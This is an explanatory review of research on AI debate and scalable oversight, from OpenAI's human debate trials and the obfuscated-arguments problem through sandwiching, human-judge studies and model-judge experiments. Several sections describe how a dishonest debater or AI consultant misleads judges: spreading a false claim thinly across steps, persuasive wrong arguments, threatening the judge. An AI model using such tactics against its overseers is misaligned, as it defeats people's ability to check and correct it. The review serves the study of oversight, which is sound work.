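In theory, cross-examination is a large gain. The 2018 result was that debate could settle problems in PSPACE, and cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs may be far too long to write out. Barnes and colleagues also thought it helped in several practical examples.

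Human debaters can only approximate cross-examination. In one version, the players went back and replayed the debate whenever an answer surprised them, which relied on good faith. Another version used teams of two, in which a partner who had left the room came back and answered from the earlier position. An opponent who suspected that the first debater's answer was merely convenient could then challenge it, and would win if their own partner could tell that answer from the returning partner's. The team had not tested this version when they published it, and a commenter soon pointed out that a liar who expected to lose could issue a challenge and have an even chance of winning by a guess. The best rules the team had found suited machines better than people, so each improvement made the method harder to run with human debaters.

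### A flaw that neither debater could find

Cross-examination works if the honest debater knows where the lie is. Barnes found a case where the honest debater did not know, while she was playing both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water must travel equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, she could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and argue that the water in one pipe was under more pressure and would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not say which step was mistaken.

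Barnes and colleagues called this the long computation problem, and it later became known as the problem of obfuscated arguments. In their debate about counting primes, the honest debater always knows which half of the range has the false count. But if neither debater can count a long range exactly and both have only a good estimate, the liar can overstate the total by 16 and spread the excess evenly, 8 in each half. Both halves look plausible, so the honest debater has to pick one at random. With each further halving, the excess in the disputed range falls to 4, then 2, then 1. After ten halvings it averages 16/1,024, so there is at most about a 1.6% chance that the liar's last claim is false. The judge checks that claim, finds it true, and rewards the liar.

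Telling judges to distrust any long argument that the other side calls suspicious would also count against honest debaters, because honest arguments can be long and a liar can claim that any of them must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the long argument is honest or not, the judge sees one debater make a complicated argument and the other object without being able to say where it goes wrong.

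Barnes and Christiano kept working on this through 2020 with more debaters. By December they thought that a liar could build such an argument for every physics question they had been using, and they had no fix. They had found a partial fix for noise by then. Crowd workers were still giving poor verdicts, so they accepted only people who answered all five questions on a short reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them. Because they could reduce the noise but had no fix for the liar's arguments, there is good evidence that those arguments stopped the work.

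The flaw also changed the kind of research Barnes and Christiano thought was needed. Debate checks reasoning that proceeds in steps, but an expert or a model may know something only because a pattern has held up across thousands of cases, and no short chain of steps will prove that to a layperson. They concluded they needed another way to check such knowledge, and that machine-learning experiments or theory would probably suit that work better than experiments with people.

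### What Barnes and Irving say became of debate

In April 2021 Barnes talked about the project on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. She was still at OpenAI but no longer worked on debate. She called "experiments" a slightly strong word for her work, which was closer to "fiddling around" with people who pretended to be models, and then changing the rules. She said the team had constructed a number of obfuscated arguments, "eyeballed" them, and become convinced enough to move on. She did not think this should convince other people, and she wanted someone to test properly whether judges can tell such arguments from honest ones. She was not sure that a test with people would settle the question, since humans may be worse at inventing obfuscated arguments than trained models would be.

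Barnes also said that she and, she thought, Christiano mostly did not expect anyone to train AI systems with debate, which changes what it means to say the team "abandoned" it. They expected to use something more like amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to copies of a model, and a new model then learns to imitate the person and the copies working together. She thought the two methods had basically the same limitations, but debate was much easier to act out with people. A tree of 30 subquestions needs 30 people who don't know what the others are doing, while a debate needs two debaters and a judge. On this view, the rules were a way to find out which problems were deep, and human debates were mostly no longer needed once the team had found a deep problem.

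Barnes next described work on imitative generalisation, Christiano's idea for checking knowledge that comes from patterns. Her example was a model that learns to label dog breeds from photographs in which every husky stands on snow, and so may learn that snow means husky. Researchers could instead search for a written guide to the breeds that lets people label the training photographs correctly, and ask those people how plausible the guide is. People who know roughly what a dog is will reject a rule about snow. People then use the chosen guide to label new photographs, and a model learns from their labels. She did not think anyone had a practical version. The scheme still depends on human judgment, but the unsolved part was how to express what a neural network knows in a form that people can read, and recruiting participants doesn't help with that.

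She also admitted that the team had generally assumed judges would follow their instructions. She and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had imagined a debater who ignores the question and tells the judge that something horrible will happen unless they vote the right way. She thought researchers would need to study how real people behave in such situations, which is close to what Irving and Askell had wanted social scientists to do. The OpenAI team spent 2019 and 2020 redesigning the game around an idealised judge, so the seven questions about judges were still mostly open when the work stopped.

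Irving gave a different account in July 2022, when he led a team at DeepMind. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, the host first asked what had happened to debate, and Irving said he was still working on it. He presented three recent papers as parts of a larger system. One used a language model to find questions that made another model misbehave. Another, GopherCite, trained a model to support its answers with quotations that people could check, so that a debate could end with facts. The third tried, with little success, to estimate when a model of human preferences was unsure, so that researchers could collect expensive human ratings where the model would learn the most from them. Irving hadn't yet built a full multi-round debate, and said that most of the major uncertainties remained. He had also decided that the judge must be able to speak during the debate, to ask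 questions and reveal misunderstandings.

Asked how hard it was to get people to rate answers, Irving said it "takes a lot of work". He said that writing instructions raters understood was a research task, and that quality improved each time his team went back to the raters and tried again. His answer doesn't support the explanation that slowness and expense drove labs away from human studies, because he said researchers would just have to do the work and that this was one reason he was hiring a cognitive scientist. The study of raters that Bridgers later led at Google DeepMind is the sort of work he had in mind.

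In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gave a neater account of this history. He said Barnes ran human debates, found flaws and fixed them in quick cycles, then got stuck on obfuscated arguments. He added that nobody has a good solution yet and that the same obstacle threatens every method of scalable oversight. His description of the cycles as quick fits the ten-debate arithmetic, since working with people was not slow once the team had stopped doing statistical comparisons.

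These recollections should be treated with some caution. Irving said in 2026 that experiments had found the problem first, but Barnes said in 2021 that the 2018 paper had already recognised that the best strategy might be impossible to compute. Her team then showed that a liar could exploit this in ordinary arguments about physics. Irving said that he hadn't fully understood the problem until a couple of years ago, so it can hardly be why he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. He was also recruiting in both of his interviews, in 2022 for a team that was meant to be building towards debate and in 2026 for a nonprofit whose main bet is that theory can solve what experiments can't.

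Barnes had less reason to flatter anyone, since she described the limits of her own work a few months after finishing it. But by then her three colleagues had left the project. A project that loses three of its four researchers may end regardless of its findings, and the people involved will naturally remember the intellectual reason best. Neither Barnes nor Irving was asked why OpenAI did not hire others to continue. Their accounts explain well why the researchers lost confidence in more human debates, but they are only weak evidence of what the managers wanted.

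### Ought's turn to a product

Ought, Stuhlmüller's nonprofit, offers a second test, since it ran human experiments on a related idea and stopped at about the same time. That idea was factored cognition, the hope that a group can do complicated thinking when each member sees only a small part. Stuhlmüller wrote that the first trials were small and used people who already knew the research, and that he planned to hire contractors for longer ones. By October 2019, according to Ought, over 60 participants were together working more than 150 hours a week, which exceeds the 117 hours of judging in the comparison above.

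The main published result came from Ought (2020). An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a small argument for the claim, with subclaims and supporting quotations, and a second expert added quotations to rebut it. Each participant saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The argument passed only if every step did. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 such arguments, in versions of different depth.

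Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the fullest arguments, the method classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, but only after the researchers had seen the results and picked the best way of combining the judgments. This amounted to rejecting an argument if almost any judge gave one of its steps less than a 23% chance. Ought called the method brittle and reported that three other settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe claims whether or not they were true.

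Ought's results were too noisy to show whether accuracy rises as arguments get deeper, as the idea predicts. Accuracy was 65% for the shallower version and 69% for the deeper one. By the formula above, confirming a difference of that size would take about 2,200 arguments at each depth. Testing the same arguments at both depths would need fewer, but Ought had 49, and experts had to write each one by hand. Experts' mistakes also contributed to 8 of the 12 cases in which a true claim failed.

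The researchers expected larger arguments and better instructions to help, and planned to move on to much longer texts. Instead, Ought ended these experiments and built Elicit, a tool that first helped people make forecasts and later answer scientific questions from the literature. Ought did not list noise among its stated reasons. In *My notes for managees at Ought*, Stuhlmüller explains that developers can train an AI system on final results alone or on small steps that people can understand. He thinks the second way may be safer if it can keep up with the first, and he calls Elicit a bet on it. Ought came to call itself a "product-driven research lab" and argued that building products is one of the best ways to affect AI safety. By April 2022, *Ought's theory of change* (Stuhlmüller and Byun) described it as an applied machine-learning lab.

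Ought's move to building tools with machine learning was less of a change than it looks. Open Philanthropy, which funded Ought from early on, recorded that building such tools was part of the plan from the start. In October 2019, while its human experiments were at full strength, Ought was already testing whether language models could break questions into parts, and got 30% accuracy on one dataset. Money doesn't explain the change either, since Ought later announced $3.8 million in new donations, including $900,000 from Christiano.

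An organisation that asks donors and users for support has an incentive to describe a change of course as progress, so the absence of complaints about noisy data is weak evidence that noise played no part. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, announced the film-review results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020). A reader, Wei Dai, later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked whether this was the final update and whether anyone knew what had happened. The thread contains no reply. Given the results, it is reasonable to guess that noise played a part, and the case for that is stronger at Ought than at OpenAI.

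## Controlled experiments with human judges

Ought needed experts to write its arguments by hand, and OpenAI's debate team needed people who could lie well about physics. By 2021 language models could supply some of that skill, so researchers began to build human studies around a model. The best known of these designs is sandwiching. If sandwiching explains what became of the 2019 programme, machine-learning researchers should have been able to run human studies without a psychologist, and those studies should have addressed the questions that Irving and Askell set out for social scientists. They did run the studies, mostly by paying contractors to find and manage the participants. But they used them to compare methods of oversight, and most of what Irving and Askell wanted to know about judges is still unknown.

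### How sandwiching works

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021. Nobody had tried it until Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, wrote out the procedure and ran a simplified version at Anthropic. The researchers start with a task that a model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Then:

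1. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question it, instruct it or retrain it, but they may not ask an expert or read anything an expert has written.
2. They stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well.
3. Experts examine the result and compare it with that of a model they have supervised themselves.
4. If the non-experts fell short, the researchers change the technique and start again.

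Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has read more medical research than any doctor, along with a lot of outdated research and amateur opinion. People with no medical training would try to make it give only sound advice, for instance by accepting only answers that stay the same when they rephrase the question many times, and doctors would then check the results. The non-experts are in the position everyone will be in if AI systems come to know more than any human, except that doctors can still catch their mistakes.

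This avoids the most expensive part of the 2019 plan, which was recruiting human debaters and having them practise lying. The model makes plausible mistakes on its own.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design further. Their participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and a published answer key replaced the experts. Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering subjects from law to sociology. Another five answered questions about short stories from the QuALITY dataset, with five minutes for each question, which is too little time to read the story. Everyone answered 100 questions with help from an Anthropic chat model and then a different 100 without it.

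| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone on both tasks. On the exam questions, however, the pooled vote was wrong 19% of the time even when its confidence rating was at the top of the scale.

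Bowman led the project, Hyun built the web interface, and three people at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited and managed the participants. Surge also trained the participants and paid them at least $20 an hour. The story questions took at most 83 hours of participants' time, or about $1,700 at that rate, before Surge's own charges. The roles that Bowman and colleagues describe do not include an experimental psychologist. So the explanation from sandwiching is right on one point, that a machine-learning team could buy the human side of an experiment as a service.

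Every participant worked with the model first and alone afterwards. Bowman and colleagues reasoned that practice would improve the later, unaided answers, so this order could only understate the model's benefit. But tiredness or boredom would make those answers worse and exaggerate the benefit. A psychologist would probably have had half the participants start alone, which would have been easy to do. The gains of 18 and 28 points are probably too large for tiredness to explain, so the main result holds.

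They also left out the best participant in each group. One scored 84% on the exam questions without help and the other 89% on the stories, so neither fitted the role of someone who knows less than the model. That is a reasonable exclusion in a sandwiching study. But Irving and Askell had hoped to find exceptional people and learn what made them good, and here the design gave the researchers a reason to remove them. (These two seem to have been good at trivia and speed-reading, which isn't the same as being good at judging arguments.)

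Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies Cotra's three roles to "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and a model writes it. The non-expert cannot say exactly what they want or check the program. An expert who did not help produce the program then assesses it.

### Debates about short stories

Bowman's group at New York University was meanwhile testing debate on the same kind of story question. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers and to back each argument with quotations. Then 194 Mechanical Turk workers chose between two answers, with 90 seconds to look through the story. They had either the story alone, the story and the quotations, or the story, the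 quotations and the arguments. Each worker answered questions under all three conditions, in varying order, so the researchers could compare the same worker's answers across conditions.

The arguments didn't help. On the largest group of questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Nearly a quarter of the 91 workers who answered a follow-up survey said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

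The study was cheap. Judges earned 15 cents a question plus 40 cents for each right answer, and writers earned about $25 a story, including bonuses. At those rates, the released part of the dataset cost a little over $11,000, split about evenly between writers and judges.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether debate works better when each argument gets a reply. They added a round of rebuttals, kept the better 16 of 32 judges and allowed five minutes for each judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% with both rounds of argument, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The arguments also made no difference when the researchers changed the payments so that answering was worthwhile only for judges who were at least 75% sure.

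Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, reversed this result. Their judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, and could question the debaters and decide when a debate ended. Because they made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered most, but they suspected that Parrish's judges had learned as much from skimming the story as from the arguments.

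They hired 12 members of the NYU debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges along with six researchers and a master's student. A judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50–50 and stops at once scores −1, and one who is certain and right at once scores 0. Being 95% sure of the wrong answer costs more than four points, so the formula rewards judges for admitting doubt.

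Judges answered correctly after 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. Only human debates gave judges a higher average score (−0.89) than they would have got by immediately answering 50–50. Human consultancies averaged −1.24, because judges took more rounds and were often confidently wrong. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

The ten-point gap is uncertain. A study needs about 260 judgments per condition to detect it reliably, by the sample-size formula used earlier for the OpenAI debates, but Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies. They also did not develop the consultancy condition until June 2023, four months after data collection began, by which time some participants had changed. After they adjusted for differences between judges, the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The work took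 nearly a year from the first pilots because, they said, the design, software and logistics were complex.

These debates did not run into obfuscated arguments, the flaw that had stopped Barnes and Christiano. This is only mildly encouraging, because a question about a story usually depends on a few passages that a debater can quote. Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average. The OpenAI physics puzzles had no text to quote, so a judge had to follow a chain of reasoning.

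In the same study, debate gave no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right 78% of the time after AI debates and 80% after AI consultancies, largely because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

Within months, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) changed that finding in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the same dataset but had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, from which a model picked the most persuasive. They hired 30 judges through the annotation company Pareto, trained them, and kept 21. The judges worked for more than 1,000 hours. They were right 60% of the time with only the question, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. Debate's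 advantage over consultancy was again ten points, this time with AI debaters.

Khan and colleagues also let judges comment between rounds in some debates. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion by language models, this had little effect on human accuracy. Irving had decided by 2022 that judges must be able to speak during a debate, and Michael and colleagues had dropped silent judges after pilots in which basic misunderstandings went uncorrected. Judges may rarely need to speak when the debaters argue clearly and quote accurately.

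### Judges who already have an opinion

None of these judges had a prior view about the story they were given. Irving and Askell had worried about people who like to hear their prejudices confirmed, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and colleagues, addresses that worry most closely. They collected 121 factual claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Each of the 68 judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about the disease, gave an answer and a confidence rating, talked with GPT-4o advisers for three rounds, and answered again. The judges took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies of about 11 minutes each, or some 160 hours in all.

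Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Debate finished ten points ahead of consultancy, the third time the gap was that size. The gap was 15 points among judges with mainstream beliefs and about five among sceptics, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues concluded that debate especially helps people with mainstream beliefs, but their test of whether the benefit differs between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

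The consultancies also show how much better AI had become at misleading judges. In 140 of them, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of those judges still had the right answer at the end. The GPT-4 consultants of 2023 had been easy to catch, though on a different task.

Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared distance between a stated probability and the truth. A perfect judge scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than always saying 50%. After consultancies, in which they talked to a single AI adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than always saying 50%. These results agree with the scores of the NYU judges and are a problem for any plan to train AI systems on human verdicts, since the training would also reward whatever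 made judges confidently wrong.

Three studies with a ten-point gap are good evidence that an opponent protects judges from a dishonest adviser, but the studies are not quite independent. Bowman is an author of five of the seven experiments in this section, and Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, is an author of Rahman's. The contrast between universities and labs is also less clear, because Bowman listed Anthropic as an affiliation on the 2023 study, and Khan's study lists it for four authors, including Bowman. Anthropic was thus involved in human debate experiments without running them as its own programme.

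### Google DeepMind's raters

The exception to Bowman's network is a Google DeepMind project in which Bridgers and colleagues studied people who check facts. They thank Irving, who co-wrote the 2019 call, for leading the company's "Rater Assist" team, so the project traces directly back to him. Bridgers, a psychologist, shares first authorship with Rishub Jain. She is the only one of the six authors with confirmed training in a behavioural science, so at least one behavioural scientist worked on the problem, and perhaps several did.

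Raters judged whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. On the 1,918 sentences with reliable labels, an AI rater that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time. The 475 people in the first wave, all from Prolific, were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time.

That looks like a reason to drop the people, but the AI rater's mistakes were not spread evenly. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On 280 sentences, no more than 62% of the runs agreed. There the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. If people judge those 280 sentences and the AI rater judges the other 1,638, on which it is right about 92% of the time, overall accuracy is

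(1,638 × 0.924 + 280 × 0.713) / 1,918 ≈ 89.3%

which beats either working alone.

Bridgers and colleagues then tested ten ways of presenting the task to separate groups of about 72 people. Without help, raters judged 69.3% of the difficult sentences correctly. Only one kind of help worked. Showing raters the AI rater's search results and the quotations it had picked out, without its reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right, but they followed it when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out.

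In one of the ten versions, raters saw a case for "accurate" beside a case for "inaccurate", which amounts to a one-round debate. They did no better than raters without help, and significantly worse than those who saw only the evidence. Bridgers and colleagues point out that the model had not been trained to argue both sides, and that this version gave raters twice as much to read as the next longest version, which may have led many of them to ignore it.

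| Debate study | What judges could look up | Compared with | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | The story, for 90 seconds | Quotations alone | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | The story, for five minutes | Quotations alone | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Only what debaters quoted | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
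| Khan and colleagues | Only what debaters quoted | Consultancy | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Only what advisers cited | Consultancy | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Bridgers and colleagues | The web | No help | 69.3% | No significant gain |

Debate helped in the studies where judges depended on what the debaters chose to reveal. Those studies also compared debate with a single adviser who was wrong half the time, so they show that two opposed advisers are better than one unreliable adviser. Whenever researchers tested the evidence without any arguments, judges did at least as well with it as with a debate. Supporters of debate can fairly reply that it is meant for future judges, who will not be able to read or understand all the evidence. The experiments with human judges here have created that situation only by hiding a text that the judges could have read.

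The last wave of the DeepMind work is the most like psychology. The researchers returned to the same pool of raters once they had gained practice, and those without help were now right 82.7% of the time on the full set. Evidence no longer helped them with the hard sentences. Showing them the AI rater's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. In an earlier round, pooled votes from raters with evidence had raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%, but that round was open to people who had already taken part. Practised raters without any help later reached 90.3% in the same arrangement, so perhaps half of the earlier gain came from practice.

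The team sought or collected roughly 6,000 hours of ratings in total. At $20 an hour, that would be about $120,000, a small sum for Google. The main cost was probably the time of the researchers, who had to repeat their experiments because participants kept improving.

### The seven questions

Irving and Askell's list is the best measure of whether these studies replaced the social scientists' programme.

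| Question | Evidence from these studies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Default skill | Accuracy in every study, but mostly from screened judges | Partly tested |
| Picking good judges | Screening in several studies, one estimate of how much judges differ | Partly tested |
| Transfer between subjects | None | Untested |
| Training | Gains from practice and feedback, with no untrained comparison group | Untested as an experiment |
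| Question types | Sorting by the AI's confidence, remarks by participants | Partly tested |
| Debate rules | Number of rounds, judges' questions, quotations, one adviser or two | Tested most |
| Groups | Pooled votes, no discussion | Partly tested |

Irving and Askell asked how well people judge with no selection or training, but hardly anyone tested such people. Of the 400 workers who took the entry test for Parrish's one-round study, 249 passed. Khan and colleagues trained their judges and dropped nine, and Michael and colleagues hired university debaters. Rahman and colleagues chose people for their beliefs, so their judges' 70% accuracy may be the closest figure for an ordinary person after a debate.

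The evidence on whether some people are much better judges than others is thin. Michael and colleagues report that their two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged. If the two split those debates evenly, an average judge would have had about a 4% chance of such a record, and with 19 people in the study, one or two perfect records would not be surprising. Their statistical model is better evidence. It estimates that a typical judge is right in about 86% of human debates, and that a judge one standard deviation better or worse is right in about 90% or 79%. This is a real difference, but it doesn't suggest that a few judges are far better than the rest. Khan and colleagues chose their judges by how far they agreed with each other and how well they explained their decisions, without looking at who was right. That method is the more useful lead because it would still work when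 nobody knows the answer.

No study tested the same judges on more than one subject. Bowman and colleagues used two subjects but recruited different judges for each, and five of the seven studies drew on the same collection of stories. From these studies, a lab couldn't tell whether judges trained on short stories could also judge claims about chemistry or law.

The evidence on training is only a little better. Michael and colleagues held regular sessions where judges and debaters reviewed debates that had gone wrong, but they had no comparison group without such sessions. A third of the mistakes in their human debates happened because the judge stopped too early, which instruction might correct. Workers in Parrish's one-round study gained about four points with practice, and Bowman's participants gained less than one. The largest improvement, from 75.1% to 82.7% at DeepMind, came with repetition,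 and some of it may reflect who chose to come back. Nobody randomly assigned people to training or no training, although psychologists have run such experiments for decades.

The DeepMind team found a practical rule: give people the questions on which repeated runs of the AI give different answers. This helps a lab decide where human ratings are worth collecting, but it doesn't explain what makes a question hard for people. Bowman's participants noticed that the chat model was more reliable on facts than on matters of interpretation, but the researchers didn't test this.

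The rules of debate received far more attention. Researchers varied the number of rounds and whether judges could speak, marked which quotations were genuine, limited the length of arguments and changed the rewards for caution. Machine-learning researchers can do this easily, since changing a rule often means editing a prompt or a web page. Barnes and Christiano had also worked on this part of the list at OpenAI without specialists.

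Majority votes were more accurate than individual judges wherever votes were counted, but only by a limited amount. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. At DeepMind, with five or six ratings per sentence, the majority was right 80.6% of the time, so raters must often have made the same mistakes. This matters for the claim that human data are too noisy for a lab. At $20 an hour, a lab can afford enough raters to remove random error, but shared errors remain however many it hires. To reduce those, researchers have to find out why people make the same mistakes. Irving and Askell were also interested in teams, but none of these studies let judges talk to one another.

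### Did sandwiching continue the 2019 plan?

There is a good case that Irving and Askell's 2019 paper influenced the later experiments. Irving and Askell wanted debaters who know more than the judge, and sandwiching needs the same gap in knowledge. Askell is an author of the Anthropic study, and Irving commented on drafts of both that study and the NYU one. Michael and colleagues describe their human debates as a variant of sandwiching, and Bowman and colleagues list debate among the techniques that researchers should test with it. Rahman and colleagues chose their COVID-19 claims using criteria drawn in part from the 2019 paper.

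But a sandwiching experiment tests a technique, and its participants represent human limits. The researcher holds their ability steady, screens out those who know too much and compares techniques. In Irving and Askell's plan, the judge was the main unknown, and the experimenter would vary the judge's training and experience and the people they worked with. Both kinds of experiment can use the same participants and software, and Cotra's proposal doesn't rule out studying the judge. Machine-learning researchers mostly tested techniques, presumably because they wanted to know which one to build.

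OpenAI's later human studies follow the same pattern. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in code. According to Bridgers and colleagues, the model outperformed individual people, but people using it did no better than the model alone. The same year, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that people in a hurry also found them easier to check. In both studies, people measured the quality of something the researchers had built.

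Sandwiching can't have caused the original decline, because OpenAI's debate team had stopped work by the end of 2020 and Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. It also didn't push many specialists out, since that team had only one. But it let labs and universities resume human studies without hiring specialists, so it is a reasonable explanation of why the vacancy lasted, for the part of the 2019 programme that concerns methods.

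The DeepMind study comes closest to testing the part about judges. Bridgers, a psychologist, helped lead it, and the researchers measured when raters trust an AI too much or too little, how ratings combine, and the effects of practice. It is a single case, and Irving had already shaped the team, so the choice of questions may reflect his influence as much as Bridgers's training. Still, the contrast with the other six studies is what one would expect if machine-learning researchers can run experiments with people well but tend to ask different questions than psychologists do.

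## Experiments with language models as judges

Language models began judging debates at the labs in 2023, more than two years after OpenAI's team had stopped its debates between people, so model judges can't explain why that team stopped. They better explain what happened when the labs returned to debate, because most of the new experiments had no human participants. Some researchers used a model as a quick substitute for a human judge, which only works if models judge roughly as people do. Others expected a model to do the overseeing in real training, so how people would have judged hardly matters.

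### How the human judge left the design

In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan tested debate at Anthropic with a version of Claude 2 as the judge. He was working from a plan that Anthropic and NYU had drawn up together, in which the judge was still "generally a human or, in some cases, an LLM" (*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*). He used the same short stories as the NYU studies. One model read the story and argued for each of two answers, and the judge saw only the arguments, with quotations that a program had checked against the text. The debaters never replied to each other, because in earlier attempts at Anthropic the models had ignored their opponents and lost track of the debate.

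Radhakrishnan then trained the debater on the judge's verdicts. The more strongly the judge preferred an answer, the more he rewarded the argument for it and penalized the opposing one. At the same time, he trained the judge on the correct answers. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a model that saw the questions without the arguments stayed at about 67%. This one run showed that training improved this judge, whereas the studies with people had left Irving and Askell's question about training open.

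He gave no particular reason for using a model judge, but he wanted to find out whether models of Claude 2's ability were good enough for debate research at all, which did not require a human judge. He listed experiments with human judges among the next steps. A similar study, which he co-wrote with Khan and colleagues, followed within months and showed AI debates to people.

OpenAI's substitution went further. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, dropped the debate as well as the person. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. If the large model merely copied its teacher, it would end up no better. They measured how far it got beyond the teacher as the "performance gap recovered":

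PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers instead of the teacher's. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for confident predictions. The method did much worse at learning to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to what Irving and Askell cared about.

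Burns and colleagues gave a practical reason for leaving people out of their experiments: "it does not require working with humans, so feedback loops are fast". They also had a scientific reason, which was that people giving ordinary human feedback mostly supervise models weaker than themselves, so experiments with them leave out the problem that superhuman models would create. When a small model teaches a large one, the supervisor is the weaker of the two, and researchers can make the gap as wide as they like. In these experiments, the gap spanned seven orders of magnitude in the computation used for the models' initial training.

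The researchers acknowledged that small models may make different mistakes from people, and that future models may imitate people more easily than today's large models imitate small ones. They also noted that large models have read a great deal of human writing, which may make it artificially easy to get human-level answers out of them. In a footnote, they suggested that someone could try labels from third graders. None of the paper's twelve authors had been a main researcher on OpenAI's 2019 debate team.

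In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind kept the debate format but used language models as "stand-ins for human judges", "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed". They ran 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, and made about five million calls to models. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models of different strength judged, which let the researchers vary the judge's ability in a way they couldn't with people.

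Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every kind of task. But debate gave little or no benefit over letting the judge answer alone, except when the judge could not see the text the question was about. Kenton and colleagues also tested consultants that chose which answer to argue for. Judges accepted these consultants' answers about equally often whether the answers were right or wrong, so training consultants on these verdicts would reward their mistakes.

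The disappointing comparison with unaided judges may be due more to the models than to debate. The researchers suspected that companies usually train models to answer questions and give them little practice at weighing two opposed arguments. People might not have that handicap, and the researchers suggested a study with human judges. They also said a key uncertainty was whether people could follow a superhuman system's arguments, which experiments with model judges cannot settle.

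### When a model is the intended overseer

By 2026 some researchers no longer used model judges as stand-ins for people. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal wanted a cheap source of reward labels, the judgments of a model's answers that are used to train it. They wrote that human labels are expensive and that companies usually collect them in advance. By the time the labels are used in training, the model has changed and no longer gives the answers they describe.

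In this version of debate, a proposer solves a problem and a critic then agrees or disagrees with the solution. The judge, a weaker model, sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is right. Across 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

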